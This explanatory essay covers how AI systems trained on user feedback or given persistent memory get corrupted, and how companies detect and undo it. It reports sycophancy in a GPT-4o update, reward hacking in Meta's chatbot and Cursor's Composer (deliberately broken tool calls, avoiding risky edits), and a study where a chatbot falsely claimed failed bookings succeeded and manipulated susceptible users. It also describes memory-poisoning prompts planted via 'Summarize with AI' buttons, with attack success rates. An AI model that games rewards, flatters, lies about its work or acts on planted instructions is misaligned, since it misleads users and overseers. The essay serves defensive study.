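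The Community Notes rule excludes some minority opinions on purpose. That makes sense for a note that X shows to everyone, since people who disagree with each other must be able to trust it. A reply to one user's question about her own poem doesn't need approval from people who would have wanted a different reply. If only a small group knows the facts about a subject, requiring broad agreement could also exclude the best-informed ratings.

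Resnick and Sami's approach is fairer to unusual people, because it judges each rater by how well they predict the opinions of a particular user or group. Someone who likes obscure horror films would have little influence on recommendations for most people, but could have a lot on those for other horror fans. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* goes further in theory, describing a way for users to decide whom to deal with that limits the damage from each malicious user. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes.

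A chatbot company can't get the same benefit while it trains one set of weights to please everyone. It would need to learn some preferences separately for each person or group, as Attenberg and colleagues did with spam. The company could then use an unusual vote for that person or group without letting it change the shared model, and an attacker's votes would mostly affect the answers he receives.

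For the shared model, a company could limit strict filtering to questions whose answers it can check. On other questions, it could discount suspicious votes only when it has other evidence of an attack, such as a group of new accounts with the same voting pattern. It should also examine a random sample of the people whose votes it removes. If speakers of one language lose their votes three times as often as everyone else, fake accounts may be targeting them, but the filter may also have learned to treat their ordinary preferences as mistakes.

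## Testing and withdrawing updates learned from users

Some misleading votes from users will get into the training data, however carefully a company weighs them. The company can still find the damage by testing the updated model before release, or notice it soon afterwards and go back to an earlier version. The GPT‑4o update of April 2025 got past OpenAI's tests, and the company had to withdraw it.

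### The flattering update to GPT‑4o

OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one candidate model. It could have stopped the 2025 update at any stage of testing. Automated tests measured the candidate's maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and experienced staff spent time talking to it. Safety tests could block a release, but they focused on harm done by malicious users. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between pairs of answers and their usage with those of other users.

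The April update combined changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while the clicks score the flattering one 0.5 points higher. With a weight of 0.3 on the clicks, the frank answer wins by 0.05 points, but raising that weight to 0.5 makes the flattering answer win by the same margin.

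The new version generally did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported flattery, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI released the update based on the automated and A/B test results, and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of clicks that the model had learned to attract. A test gives independent evidence only if it measures something that the training didn't reward. Deliberate attacks pose the same problem, since someone who casts false votes during training can keep casting them during the test.

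OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it saw that the model was too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

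The instructions may have been part of the cause as well as the remedy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which considers the release premature, quotes an OpenAI model designer as writing that the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". A company can replace such a message much faster than it can replace a model, which makes the message worth checking first.

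No attacker was trying to hide this fault, and it was easy to notice because it affected so many conversations. A false claim about one company's product might come up in only a few conversations a day and could easily go unnoticed during a weekend of monitoring.

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with model behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even small updates. These promises address the right weaknesses, but OpenAI made them within days of the rollback, so they show what it intended to do without showing how well the new process works.

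### Training Meta's chatbot on hearts

Meta had a similar experience when it trained a chatbot to win heart emojis, which users can attach to answers they love. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same reward signals for helpfulness and safety but a different weight on the predicted hearts, and tested all three on real users.

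| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye too early, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A company that only counted hearts would have chosen this version. Han and colleagues noticed the problem by reading the answers and thought the middle version struck a better balance.

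The reward model for hearts also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the researchers kept the hostile examples and relied on the safety signal to counteract them. That may be reasonable for dangerous requests, but it would do less against a false claim about a product, which breaks no safety rule. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

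An attacker could have manipulated the A/B test. Each version answered about a million prompts, and only about 0.1% of the baseline's answers got a heart, so the 28% increase was roughly 280 hearts on top of about 1,000. An attacker could produce that many with a few hundred accounts, but would have to work out which version each account was using. Even without an attacker, small effects are hard to measure this way. The 9.7% increase was only just statistically significant, and detecting one half as large would take about four times as many prompts.

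OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should be harder to win with flattery. Meta's researchers also considered long-term signals, but warned that signals such as whether a person keeps using the chatbot are much harder to predict from a single answer.

### Manipulating the users who are easiest to please

A model can also learn to treat some users worse than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* tested this with simulated users by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that other language models produced.

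In one setting, the chatbot had to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often claimed the booking had succeeded. In another setting, simulated users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot acting as a therapist. Some rated it highly for encouraging what they already wanted to do. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

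The usual tests missed the harmful behavior. The trained models often scored about the same as before on public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores showed no difference. An A/B test might have made the harmful version look better, because the people it harmed gave it good ratings.

Reading real conversations would work better than a benchmark, but only with a large enough sample. A random sample of 100 conversations would include two with susceptible users on average, and there is a 13% chance it would include none. A sample of 1,000 would include about 20. A company could improve its chances of finding manipulation by sampling conversations with unusually good ratings, because successful manipulation would have led to good ratings.

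The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, in amounts up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the therapist from encouraging harm but improved the benchmark scores. That is arguably worse than having no effect, because a company could conclude from the scores that the problem had gone away. The researchers also used GPT‑4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and it stopped the booking assistant from lying about its success. But the assistant then learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

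The simulated users were much cruder than real ones, and the researchers call one of their settings unrealistic. Larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, developed similar behaviour, but all of them date from 2024. The experiments are better evidence of what release tests can miss than of how often commercial models manipulate people. The researchers also think users could attack a model by training it to behave harmfully only with people who match a certain profile, and a general test would be unlikely to include such people.

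### Retraining Composer on live use

Cursor gives itself much less time to find such faults. The company first trained on live use with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, then:

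expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training on this reward teaches Tab to make a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, which carries out whole coding tasks. Each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens from sessions with the current version. Short cycles help because the training works best on reactions to the version it is adjusting. Older data raises the risk of pushing a habit past the point where it helps. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay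 before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest but could add up over many cycles.

Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking. In one, Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer, which uses tools to read files and run commands, had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The same problem could arise at any company that discards suspicious data, because the model isn't penalized for anything in the discarded examples.

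In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward. The share of edits that users kept probably would not have revealed the problem, and might even have risen, because Composer was avoiding the edits it was more likely to get wrong. A company that trains on a success rate should also track how often the model attempts the task.

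Before each release, Cursor runs tests that include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) puts the median task at 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks. Like Gmail's golden set, CursorBench is a fixed standard that users' votes can't change. Other tests cover particular habits, such as leaving the code alone when the user has only asked a question. A model that had become too reluctant to edit would do very well on that test, so no single test is enough.

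A score also doesn't always show how a model got its answers. In one simulated task, Composer 2.5 had to rewrite a deleted feature, but it recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover file. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company found such shortcuts by using AI tools to monitor the model.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because they complain when their code doesn't work. This is true of faults users can see, but the insecure code in the experiments of Hillel and colleagues would run normally, so a programmer might keep it, which would reward the model for writing it.

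Cognition, another company that makes coding tools, also retrains on feedback from real use, but its engineers decide what to change. When users complained that a model kept reporting bugs that didn't exist, Cognition realised that the model had no efficient way to look up definitions elsewhere in the code. The engineers gave it tools to do so and retrained it. An automatic system might have taught the model to report fewer bugs without anyone discovering the cause.

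SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. The product is now called Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

### Fourteen checkpoints in three days

OpenAI concluded that GPT‑4o had a serious fault about three days after the release began. If Cursor took as long to notice a serious fault, it could have released 14 more checkpoints in the meantime (72 hours ÷ 5 hours per checkpoint). The table treats every cycle as ending in a release and uses two hours for Tab, the slower end of its range of 1.5 to 2 hours.

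| Time until someone notices | New checkpoints at Composer's pace | New checkpoints at Tab's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 | 12 |
| 3 days | 14 | 36 |
| 2 weeks | 67 | 168 |

Each checkpoint builds on the one before, so a fault in one can carry over to later ones. Later checkpoints also learn from users' reactions to faulty answers, which may make the fault worse.

Frequent releases also make a slow decline harder to see. Suppose a company compares each checkpoint only with the previous one and accepts a drop of up to 1% in a test score, since scores vary by chance. After 14 releases, the score could be 13% lower (0.99^14 is about 0.87), even though every release passed. The company can prevent this by also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version.

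If Cursor has kept all 14 checkpoints, it can find the first bad one in at most four tests by testing one in the middle, then searching the earlier or later half in the same way, depending on the result. This works if the fault persists once it appears and Cursor has a reliable test for it. Cursor would also lose less by going back than OpenAI would, because it would lose only three days of learning, while a major GPT‑4o update combined many improvements.

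### Cleaning the data as well as the model

Restoring an old checkpoint removes the fault from the model but not from the stored data. Many users of the flattering GPT‑4o presumably gave its answers a thumbs-up. If OpenAI kept those ratings and later trained a reward model on them, the new model could learn to prefer flattery again. After a deliberate attack, restoring the checkpoint would also leave the false ratings in the data and the attacker's accounts active.

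A system like Cursor's is less exposed to old data because it trains mainly on reactions to the current version. Other designs deliberately reuse old data. *CLaaS* (2026), for example, proposes a service that would let any company train its AI agents on live use and would keep past sessions in a "replay buffer" for further training. A false reaction in the buffer could affect the model again after a rollback.

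Cursor keeps old sessions as well. In autumn 2026 an attacker used a stolen key to copy some of them from storage that the company shared with Fireworks, a supplier. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes the copied sessions as mostly from 2025 and belonging to users whose settings allowed training on their data. The attacker did not poison any data, but the incident shows that training data can outlast hundreds of checkpoints and be stored in places that a rollback doesn't affect.

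To retrain a model without bad data, a company needs to know which account each example came from, when it arrived, which checkpoint wrote the answer, and how the user reacted. It also needs to know which examples went into each checkpoint and reward model, and everywhere it has sent copies. Suppose investigators trace an attack to 40 accounts that cast 200 false votes in total over two months, on a service that collects a million ratings a day. With these records, the company can delete the 200 votes and see which models learned from them. If it knows only the dates, it has to discard about 60 million ratings or leave the false ones in.

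Labelling saved training examples with the model version that produced them is already routine. Cursor did this during Composer 2's training on simulated tasks so that it could resume after a crash. Recording which account each example came from is harder because it conflicts with privacy. Anthropic removes user IDs. A company could instead replace each ID with a random code, let only a small investigations team link the code to an account, and delete the link after a set time. This protects privacy less than deleting the link immediately, so the company should keep it only as long as investigations need it.

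Even with perfect records, a company can't fully reconstruct the training it lost. After it removes the attacker's votes, the remaining honest reactions are still to answers from the faulty checkpoints, and nobody knows how those users would have reacted to a clean model's answers. For a company that retrains every few hours, it may be better to discard those reactions too, restore the last good checkpoint, block the attacker's accounts and collect new feedback. A company that releases a few large updates a year has more to lose by starting again, so good records are more useful to it.

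## False entries in an assistant's memory

Memory poisoning means getting a false fact or an unwanted instruction saved in the notes an assistant keeps about a user. A company can test a new model before releasing it, but those tests don't cover notes the assistant writes later. As with prompt injection in general, an outsider only needs the assistant to read a web page, document or email containing the planted text. The assistant may act on the resulting note long afterward.

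### How a note reaches a later answer

Suppose a user mentions that she is vegetarian, and a month later asks the same assistant for a restaurant recommendation. The first conversation can affect the second only if the assistant judges the fact worth saving, stores it, retrieves it when she asks, and adds it to the text that the model reads with her question.

In some products, the model itself selects what to save and calls a tool to store it. In others, a separate program selects what to keep from the conversation afterwards, often rewording it. Both methods can produce false entries because the conversation may include web pages or emails as well as the user's messages, and a language model can't reliably tell who wrote what. For example, a sentence on a web page about what "the user" likes can be saved as a note about the person using the assistant.

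*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways for text to get into an assistant's memory. The assistant may obey an explicit request to remember something, or follow a standing instruction to save whatever seems important. It may also summarise a long conversation to free up space, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure.

They list nine weaknesses that make this exploitable. Two are in the model, which confuses instructions with data and loses track of sources. Two are in the operator's instructions, which tend to be vague about what to save and to treat all sources alike when summarising. The other five are in the surrounding software:

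- Nothing checks a note before the software saves it.
- Text from every source sits in the same context.
- An outsider can trigger a summary by sending a long text.
- Nothing checks a new procedure.
- An agent that keeps refining its procedures can build a harmful step in more firmly each time.

The simplest way to use saved notes is to show the model all of them every time. A product that selects notes can use another model to pick the relevant ones, or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. An attacker can make his false note more likely to be selected by wording it like the question he expects the user to ask. Once a false note is in the context, such as one saying that the user loves a certain restaurant chain, the model has little basis for distinguishing it from a true one.

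### The "Summarize with AI" buttons

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were using this weakness to promote themselves. Most major assistants accept links that open a conversation with a prompt already filled in. The companies put such links behind buttons with labels like "Summarize with AI". The prompt contained a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Users could see the prompt in the link's address by hovering over the button, though presumably few did.

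Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Many prompts only named a website as a good source, but the most aggressive were written to save a whole paragraph of advertising copy.

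The senders didn't need to know anything about attacking AI systems. Microsoft traced the prompts to publicly available tools, including CiteMET, a package of ready-to-use code for adding such buttons to a website. Sellers describe tools like this as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO, or search engine optimization, means getting a site ranked higher in search results). Some plugins do the same job. The attack costs almost nothing because one button works for every visitor and each visitor uses their own account.

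These figures count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the note. It found that success varied by assistant and changed over time. In several cases, previously reported behaviour no longer occurred in Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant. On the other hand, a search of email traffic would miss buttons on web pages that nobody had emailed. *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, a blog post by the security company Reflectiz, reports such buttons on live marketing and product comparison pages, but adds that most links with pre-filled prompts are benign.

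One such note might only bias a few answers towards a company's products. The effect could be more serious if the subject is health or investments, or if the assistant trusts strangers' comments on a site because it trusts the site.

### Written, retrieved and acted on

Microsoft's count leaves open how often a planted note works. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured this in experiments on six models. An attack has to succeed at three steps:

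chance of success = chance that the assistant saves the note × chance that it retrieves the note × chance that it acts on the note

The researchers hid text in 700 documents, such as news articles, legal filings and computer code. In 500 of them, the text was meant to change how the assistant talked to the user, for example by adding a false note that the user preferred some brand. In the other 200, it was meant to change what the assistant did with its tools, such as where it sent files. One language model wrote the hidden text and another criticised failed attempts, until the process produced a template that worked with many documents and false notes.

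The table gives the results for the first aim when the model managed its own memory and the later question was on a related subject. The last column is the product of the other three.

| Model | Saved the false note | Retrieved it | Acted on it once retrieved | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% | 40% |
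| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% | 66% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% | 78% |

Multiplying the rates gives only a rough estimate, because the researchers tested saving separately from the later steps. Their own estimates of the whole attack's success ranged from 41% to 74%. GPT-5.5 saved the note 99.8% of the time, but the attack changed its later behaviour about half as often.

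When the later question was on an unrelated subject, the assistants retrieved the false note only 3–8% of the time and rarely acted on it even then. This doesn't hurt an attacker who wants to promote a brand of running shoe, since he only cares about conversations about shoes. The user, meanwhile, rarely sees anything odd in her other conversations.

Attacks on tool use succeeded from start to finish between 3% and 66% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best because it saved only 6.5% of the false notes in these attacks, often explicitly refusing. Instructions and memory tools also matter. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false notes when the researchers gave it ones in the style of Claude's or Gemini's, so a company may be able to reduce the problem without training a new model.

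The attacks also worked on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, where the assistant saved the false note in 24 of 25 attempts on each. This shows that the laboratory findings carry over to real products. But Pulipaka and colleagues chose these attempts from attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so 96% is not the success rate of a typical new attack.

### Assistants that save more

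An assistant's design can make its memory much easier or harder to poison. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two AI agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the same language model. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its saved memory into the model's context at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model searches it.

On average, OpenClaw saved the planted text in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Saved text affected a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

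The difference was greatest for false facts that came without an instruction to remember them. OpenClaw saved 8% of these and Hermes saved 65%. A cautious rule about what to save is probably the easiest defence, but the assistant would also fail to save things the user wanted it to remember, a loss the study did not measure. The study also used only one model, and in many cases the researchers pasted in the harmful text with a label instead of letting the agent find it.

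Rewording notes before saving them gives some protection because the harmful part may get lost, but it isn't reliable. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to survive this step, with success rates of up to 95%.

### One planted text over many sessions

Most of these experiments tested a single later conversation, but people use an assistant for months. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed agents through 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and workplace chat tasks, some up to 60 sessions long. They planted one harmful text, usually in the first session, and did nothing more. They repeated this with five memory systems.

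The table shows the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. In the middle column, a language model had improved the planted text by testing it repeatedly against each memory system. In the last column, the memory already held about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation, and the sequences mixed all four kinds of work.

| Memory system | Ordinary planted text | Improved text | Memory already full of ordinary conversations |
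|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21% | 44% | 5% |
| Graphiti | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Letta | 15% | 46% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 21% | 3% |
| Memora | 20% | 30% | 5% |

Part of the drop in the last column comes from mixing different kinds of work, since a text about banking matters less when the agent is booking a hotel. But the rates in that column were also lower than in mixed sequences without the earlier conversations. The agent retrieved the planted note less often when it had more notes to choose from. Experiments that start with an empty memory therefore probably overstate the danger to someone who has used an assistant for a year.

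A low success rate per task still adds up. With Memora, the agent did what the attacker wanted in only 5% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45% of the sequences. One success may be enough for an attacker who wants a copy of a single confidential email.

Graphiti's low figures show how much depends on retrieval. It stored some version of the planted text almost every time, but its search returns only short facts extracted from past sessions. In one case the researchers examined, those facts omitted the harmful instruction. The text was still stored, so a change to the search could in principle make it dangerous later.

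### Screening text before saving it

The obvious defence is to check each note before saving it, but the checks work best on attacks that are easy to recognise. Dash and colleagues tried four prompt injection detectors. The best caught 84% of the malicious texts with obvious signs of manipulation and 43% of those without, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless texts. Another wrongly flagged 53% of harmless texts, which would make an assistant's memory almost useless.

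In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent agents emails and calendar invitations containing false information, such as a new email address for a colleague, so that when the user later asked the agent to write to that colleague, the message would go to the attacker. The agents saved the text about 98% of the time and acted on it in about 60% of tests. A GPT model asked to look for prompt injection caught 85% of the emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests.

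In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested his own company's memory software by adding plain false statements with no traces of manipulation, such as the wrong number of playlists on a user's Spotify account. The software's screening caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in another test, but it blocked none of the 360 false statements. A filter can't detect a wrong number without getting the right one from another source.

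The false statements made up about 1.2% of the memory, and the assistant's accuracy on the test questions fell from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi describes this as losing two-thirds of the memory's value. That overstates the loss, because he had written three false statements for each of the 120 test questions. Answers on other subjects may have been as good as before.

Torres and colleagues had more success with a broader check. In its strictest form, a language model scores every proposed note on seven points, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour, whether it comes from a trusted source and whether it contradicts other notes. A second model looks for signs that the note has distorted the first model's scores. Another check screens notes when the agent retrieves them. Together, these checks cut the attacks' success rate from about 60% to below 12% on average with three of the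 four models, and to 20% with the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B.

The checks made the assistants only slightly less useful. On questions about a simulated working week, answers were scored from 0 to 1 for how closely they matched the correct ones, and most models' scores fell by 0.01 to 0.04. But five days of invented emails are an easy test of memory, and the attackers didn't know about the checks.

Pulipaka and colleagues found that an attacker who knows about a defence can sometimes get round it. They used software to find the most effective wording for an instruction not to save notes from outside documents. With this instruction, Kimi K2.6 saved 6% of the false notes, but it saved 65% when the attack was adapted to the instruction. Marking outside text as untrusted and adding a simpler instruction kept Kimi at 3% against both attacks, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still saved more than half of the notes.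 Under these instructions, the models still saved what users directly asked them to remember.

### Labelling where a note came from

If a filter can't tell whether a note is true, the software can at least record where it came from. Karunanidhi's system ranks notes partly by how similar they are to the question and partly by how trustworthy their origin is. Leaving out some smaller terms, the formula is:

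score = a × similarity + b × trust

Trust is 0.7 for notes from the user's own conversations and 0 for notes from untrusted sources. An untrusted note ranks above one of the user's own only if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × b ÷ a, where a is the weight on similarity and b is the weight on trust. The company shipped the software with a set to 0.60 and b to 0.15, so the margin was 0.175. The false statements imitated the wording of the questions and scored 0.32 higher on similarity than the true ones, so the trust labels made almost no difference.

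Changing a to 0.45 and b to 0.35 raises the margin to 0.54. That helped against the attack, but Karunanidhi then tried the same setting on a memory with no false statements. The correct answers in that memory had come from untrusted sources, as they might if the user had received them by email.

| What the memory contained | Weight on origin (b) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No false statements | Shipped setting | 85% |
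| False statements | 0 | 30% |
| False statements | 0.15 | 32% |
| False statements | 0.35 | 48% |
| True answers from untrusted sources | 0 | 86% |
| True answers from untrusted sources | 0.35 | 4% |

With the higher weight, the assistant never retrieved the notes it needed. In nearly all these cases it said it didn't know, which is better than a false answer. But a memory that ignores everything from email and the web would be of little use to many people. Karunanidhi suggests, but hasn't tested, limiting the share of the context that untrusted notes can fill, so that they neither fill the whole context nor disappear from it.

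A note's label also has to stay accurate when the assistant rewords the source. If an assistant summarises a web page and saves the summary, the software may record the assistant as the author. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) calls this laundering and describes a system that prevents it by giving every note the lowest trust level among its sources.

The "Summarize with AI" buttons expose another gap because they put the company's words in the box where the user normally types, so software that labels text by how it arrived would record them as the user's own. A product would have to treat a prompt from a link as outside text until the user has edited or approved it. It could also refuse to save memories in response to such a prompt, which would barely affect honest websites, since summarizing a page doesn't require saving a memory.

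### Limiting what a note can do

Louck's system lets the assistant read untrusted notes but restricts what it can do based on them. Before the assistant makes a payment, changes a setting or sends data because of such a note, it needs support from two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that exact action. For example, if a note gives a supplier's new bank account, the assistant can mention it but can't pay into the account until the company's own records and the bank both confirm it, or the user approves that payment.

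In tests on eight models, unprotected agents carried out the attacker's action 84% of the time when the note was plainly from outside and 68% when it had been laundered. Agents with the restrictions never did, and they completed 96% of ordinary tasks, the same as unprotected agents. When Louck removed the option to confirm an action, task completion fell to 77%.

The protection burdens the user, who has to approve any legitimate action that relies on outside information without two trusted sources behind it. The tests used prepared scenarios, so they don't measure how many such requests a real person would get in a week. Someone who gets twenty a day will probably start approving them without reading. The protection also depends on correct labels.

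Most importantly, the restrictions apply only to the assistant's actions, not its answers. Louck found that false notes still biased the assistant's answers under every defence he tested, including his own. His system would stop the assistant from sending money to a stranger because of a false note, but a false note could still make it recommend a particular accounting program, which is what the companies in Microsoft's report were attempting.

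### Expiry and deletion

False notes would do less damage if they expired. In Yang and colleagues' longer sequences, the planted text had no expiry date, but with four of the five memory systems it still had less effect after 30 sessions than in the first ten. It didn't fade with Letta, which keeps some information permanently in the context.

Discarding the least useful notes doesn't solve the problem, because a false note can look very useful. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), attacks on a memory that did this succeeded about 80% of the time, at least as often as when the agent kept everything. They succeeded much less often when the origin of each note was taken into account. A fixed expiry date would be simpler, but it would also delete a note about an allergy that the user mentioned once, two years ago. A reasonable compromise might be to let notes from outside sources expire unless the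 user confirms them.

Users can also delete false notes, if they can find them. Microsoft advises people to check what their assistant has saved, remove anything they don't recognise and consider clearing the memory after clicking a suspicious link. Copilot shows users a list of saved memories, but a note calling a website a reliable source for recipes would be easy to overlook among two hundred others.

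Deleting the original note may not be enough, because an agent that acts on a false note may save a record of what it did, and that record then contains the same instruction. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, when the planted text came up in later tasks, at least part of it came from such a record 18% to 40% of the time, depending on the memory system. With the improved texts, the range was 37% to 63%. When a user deletes a note, the software should therefore also find the notes that came from it, which is possible only if the software has recorded the connection.

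### Adware and browser hijackers

Microsoft compares the hidden prompts to adware, software that forces unwanted advertising on people. A browser hijacker, a closely related program, changes someone's home page or search engine and often comes bundled with software they wanted. Someone who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button similarly gets a useful service along with a lasting change they didn't ask for.

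Browser makers could ask the user before letting another program change the search engine, and offer a button to restore the original settings, without having to judge whether each new search engine was good. An assistant could likewise ask before saving any note about whom to trust, what to recommend or where to send things. Few legitimate notes are of this kind, so the questions should be rare enough that people read them.

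Restoring the original settings is harder with an assistant's memory than with a browser. Most people can return a browser to its standard configuration without losing much, but an assistant's memory starts empty, so a user who clears it loses everything the assistant has learned about her. Dated backups would help, as saved checkpoints do for a model. If she remembers clicking a suspicious button on Tuesday, she could restore Monday's memory and lose only a few days of notes.

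But she first has to notice that something is wrong. People see a hijacked home page whenever they open the browser, but a biased recommendation looks like any other. Microsoft suggests asking the assistant why it made a recommendation, though a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong. The product has a record of which notes it put in the context, and could list them under each answer with their dates and origins. A user who asks about accounting software could then see that the advice draws on a note from the website of the company that sells it.

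## Stores that many users can write to

A false note in a personal memory misleads one person, but in a shared store it can mislead everyone who asks about the subject. Wikipedia has dealt with this problem since 2001, because it lets almost anyone change what everyone else reads. Vandalism there ranges from swear words to carefully written articles about wars that never took place.

Wikimedia Phabricator's *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia* lists four stages at which Wikipedia catches bad edits. Filters block some before publication, and programs reverse others within seconds. Volunteers who check recent changes catch more within minutes. Editors find the rest by chance, usually days later but occasionally after years.

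### Edit filters

An edit filter is a rule that software applies to every edit before saving it. Filter 50, for example, detects shouting. It warns a new user who adds more than 12 characters to an article, including at least five capital letters in a row. The user can then revise the edit or report that the filter has made a mistake. Other filters silently log the edit, tag it for someone to check, or refuse to save it.

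The software can also block users automatically, but *You Shall Not Publish* (Vaseva and Müller-Birn, 2020) found no sign that English Wikipedia had ever used this option. Many editors disliked the idea of a program banning people indefinitely.

In January 2019, English Wikipedia had 201 active edit filters. It hid the details of 91 of them, mainly because persistent vandals could study a public filter to get round it. Anyone could propose a filter, but only about 150 trusted editors could create one. They usually let a new filter log edits for a while without acting on them, much like a dark launch. Each filter makes edits take slightly longer to save, so the community limits the total number of conditions the filters can check.

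Filters work best on patterns that a simple rule can describe, like heavy use of capital letters. Such a rule can't be used to check whether a battle happened.

### When ClueBot NG stopped working

ClueBot NG uses machine learning to recognise vandalism on Wikipedia and restore the previous version of the page. In the first half of 2011 it went down four times, for several days to several weeks each time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these outages to study the bot's effect.

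When Wikipedia's bot ClueBot NG was down, bad edits lasted almost twice as long before someone reversed them. Editors reversed a smaller share of bad edits during these breakdowns but dealt with the others later, so the bot mainly made the cleanup faster. Because the bot can make mistakes, any administrator can switch it off by changing a page to "False", according to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*.

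Bots seem to help less when a repair needs judgement. *Timely quality problem resolution in peer production systems* (2025) examined 4,473 quality problems that someone had already noticed in Wikipedia articles, and found that the number of bots editing an article had no effect on how long the repair took.

### Patrol and the hoaxes that survived it

Wikipedia volunteers watch a list of recent changes, and many keep a watchlist of articles they care about. In a study that The Signpost (2009) reported, half of all vandalism lasted four minutes or less. Patrollers corrected most blatant cases within seconds. The rest lasted until an ordinary reader or editor happened to notice them, which could take much longer.

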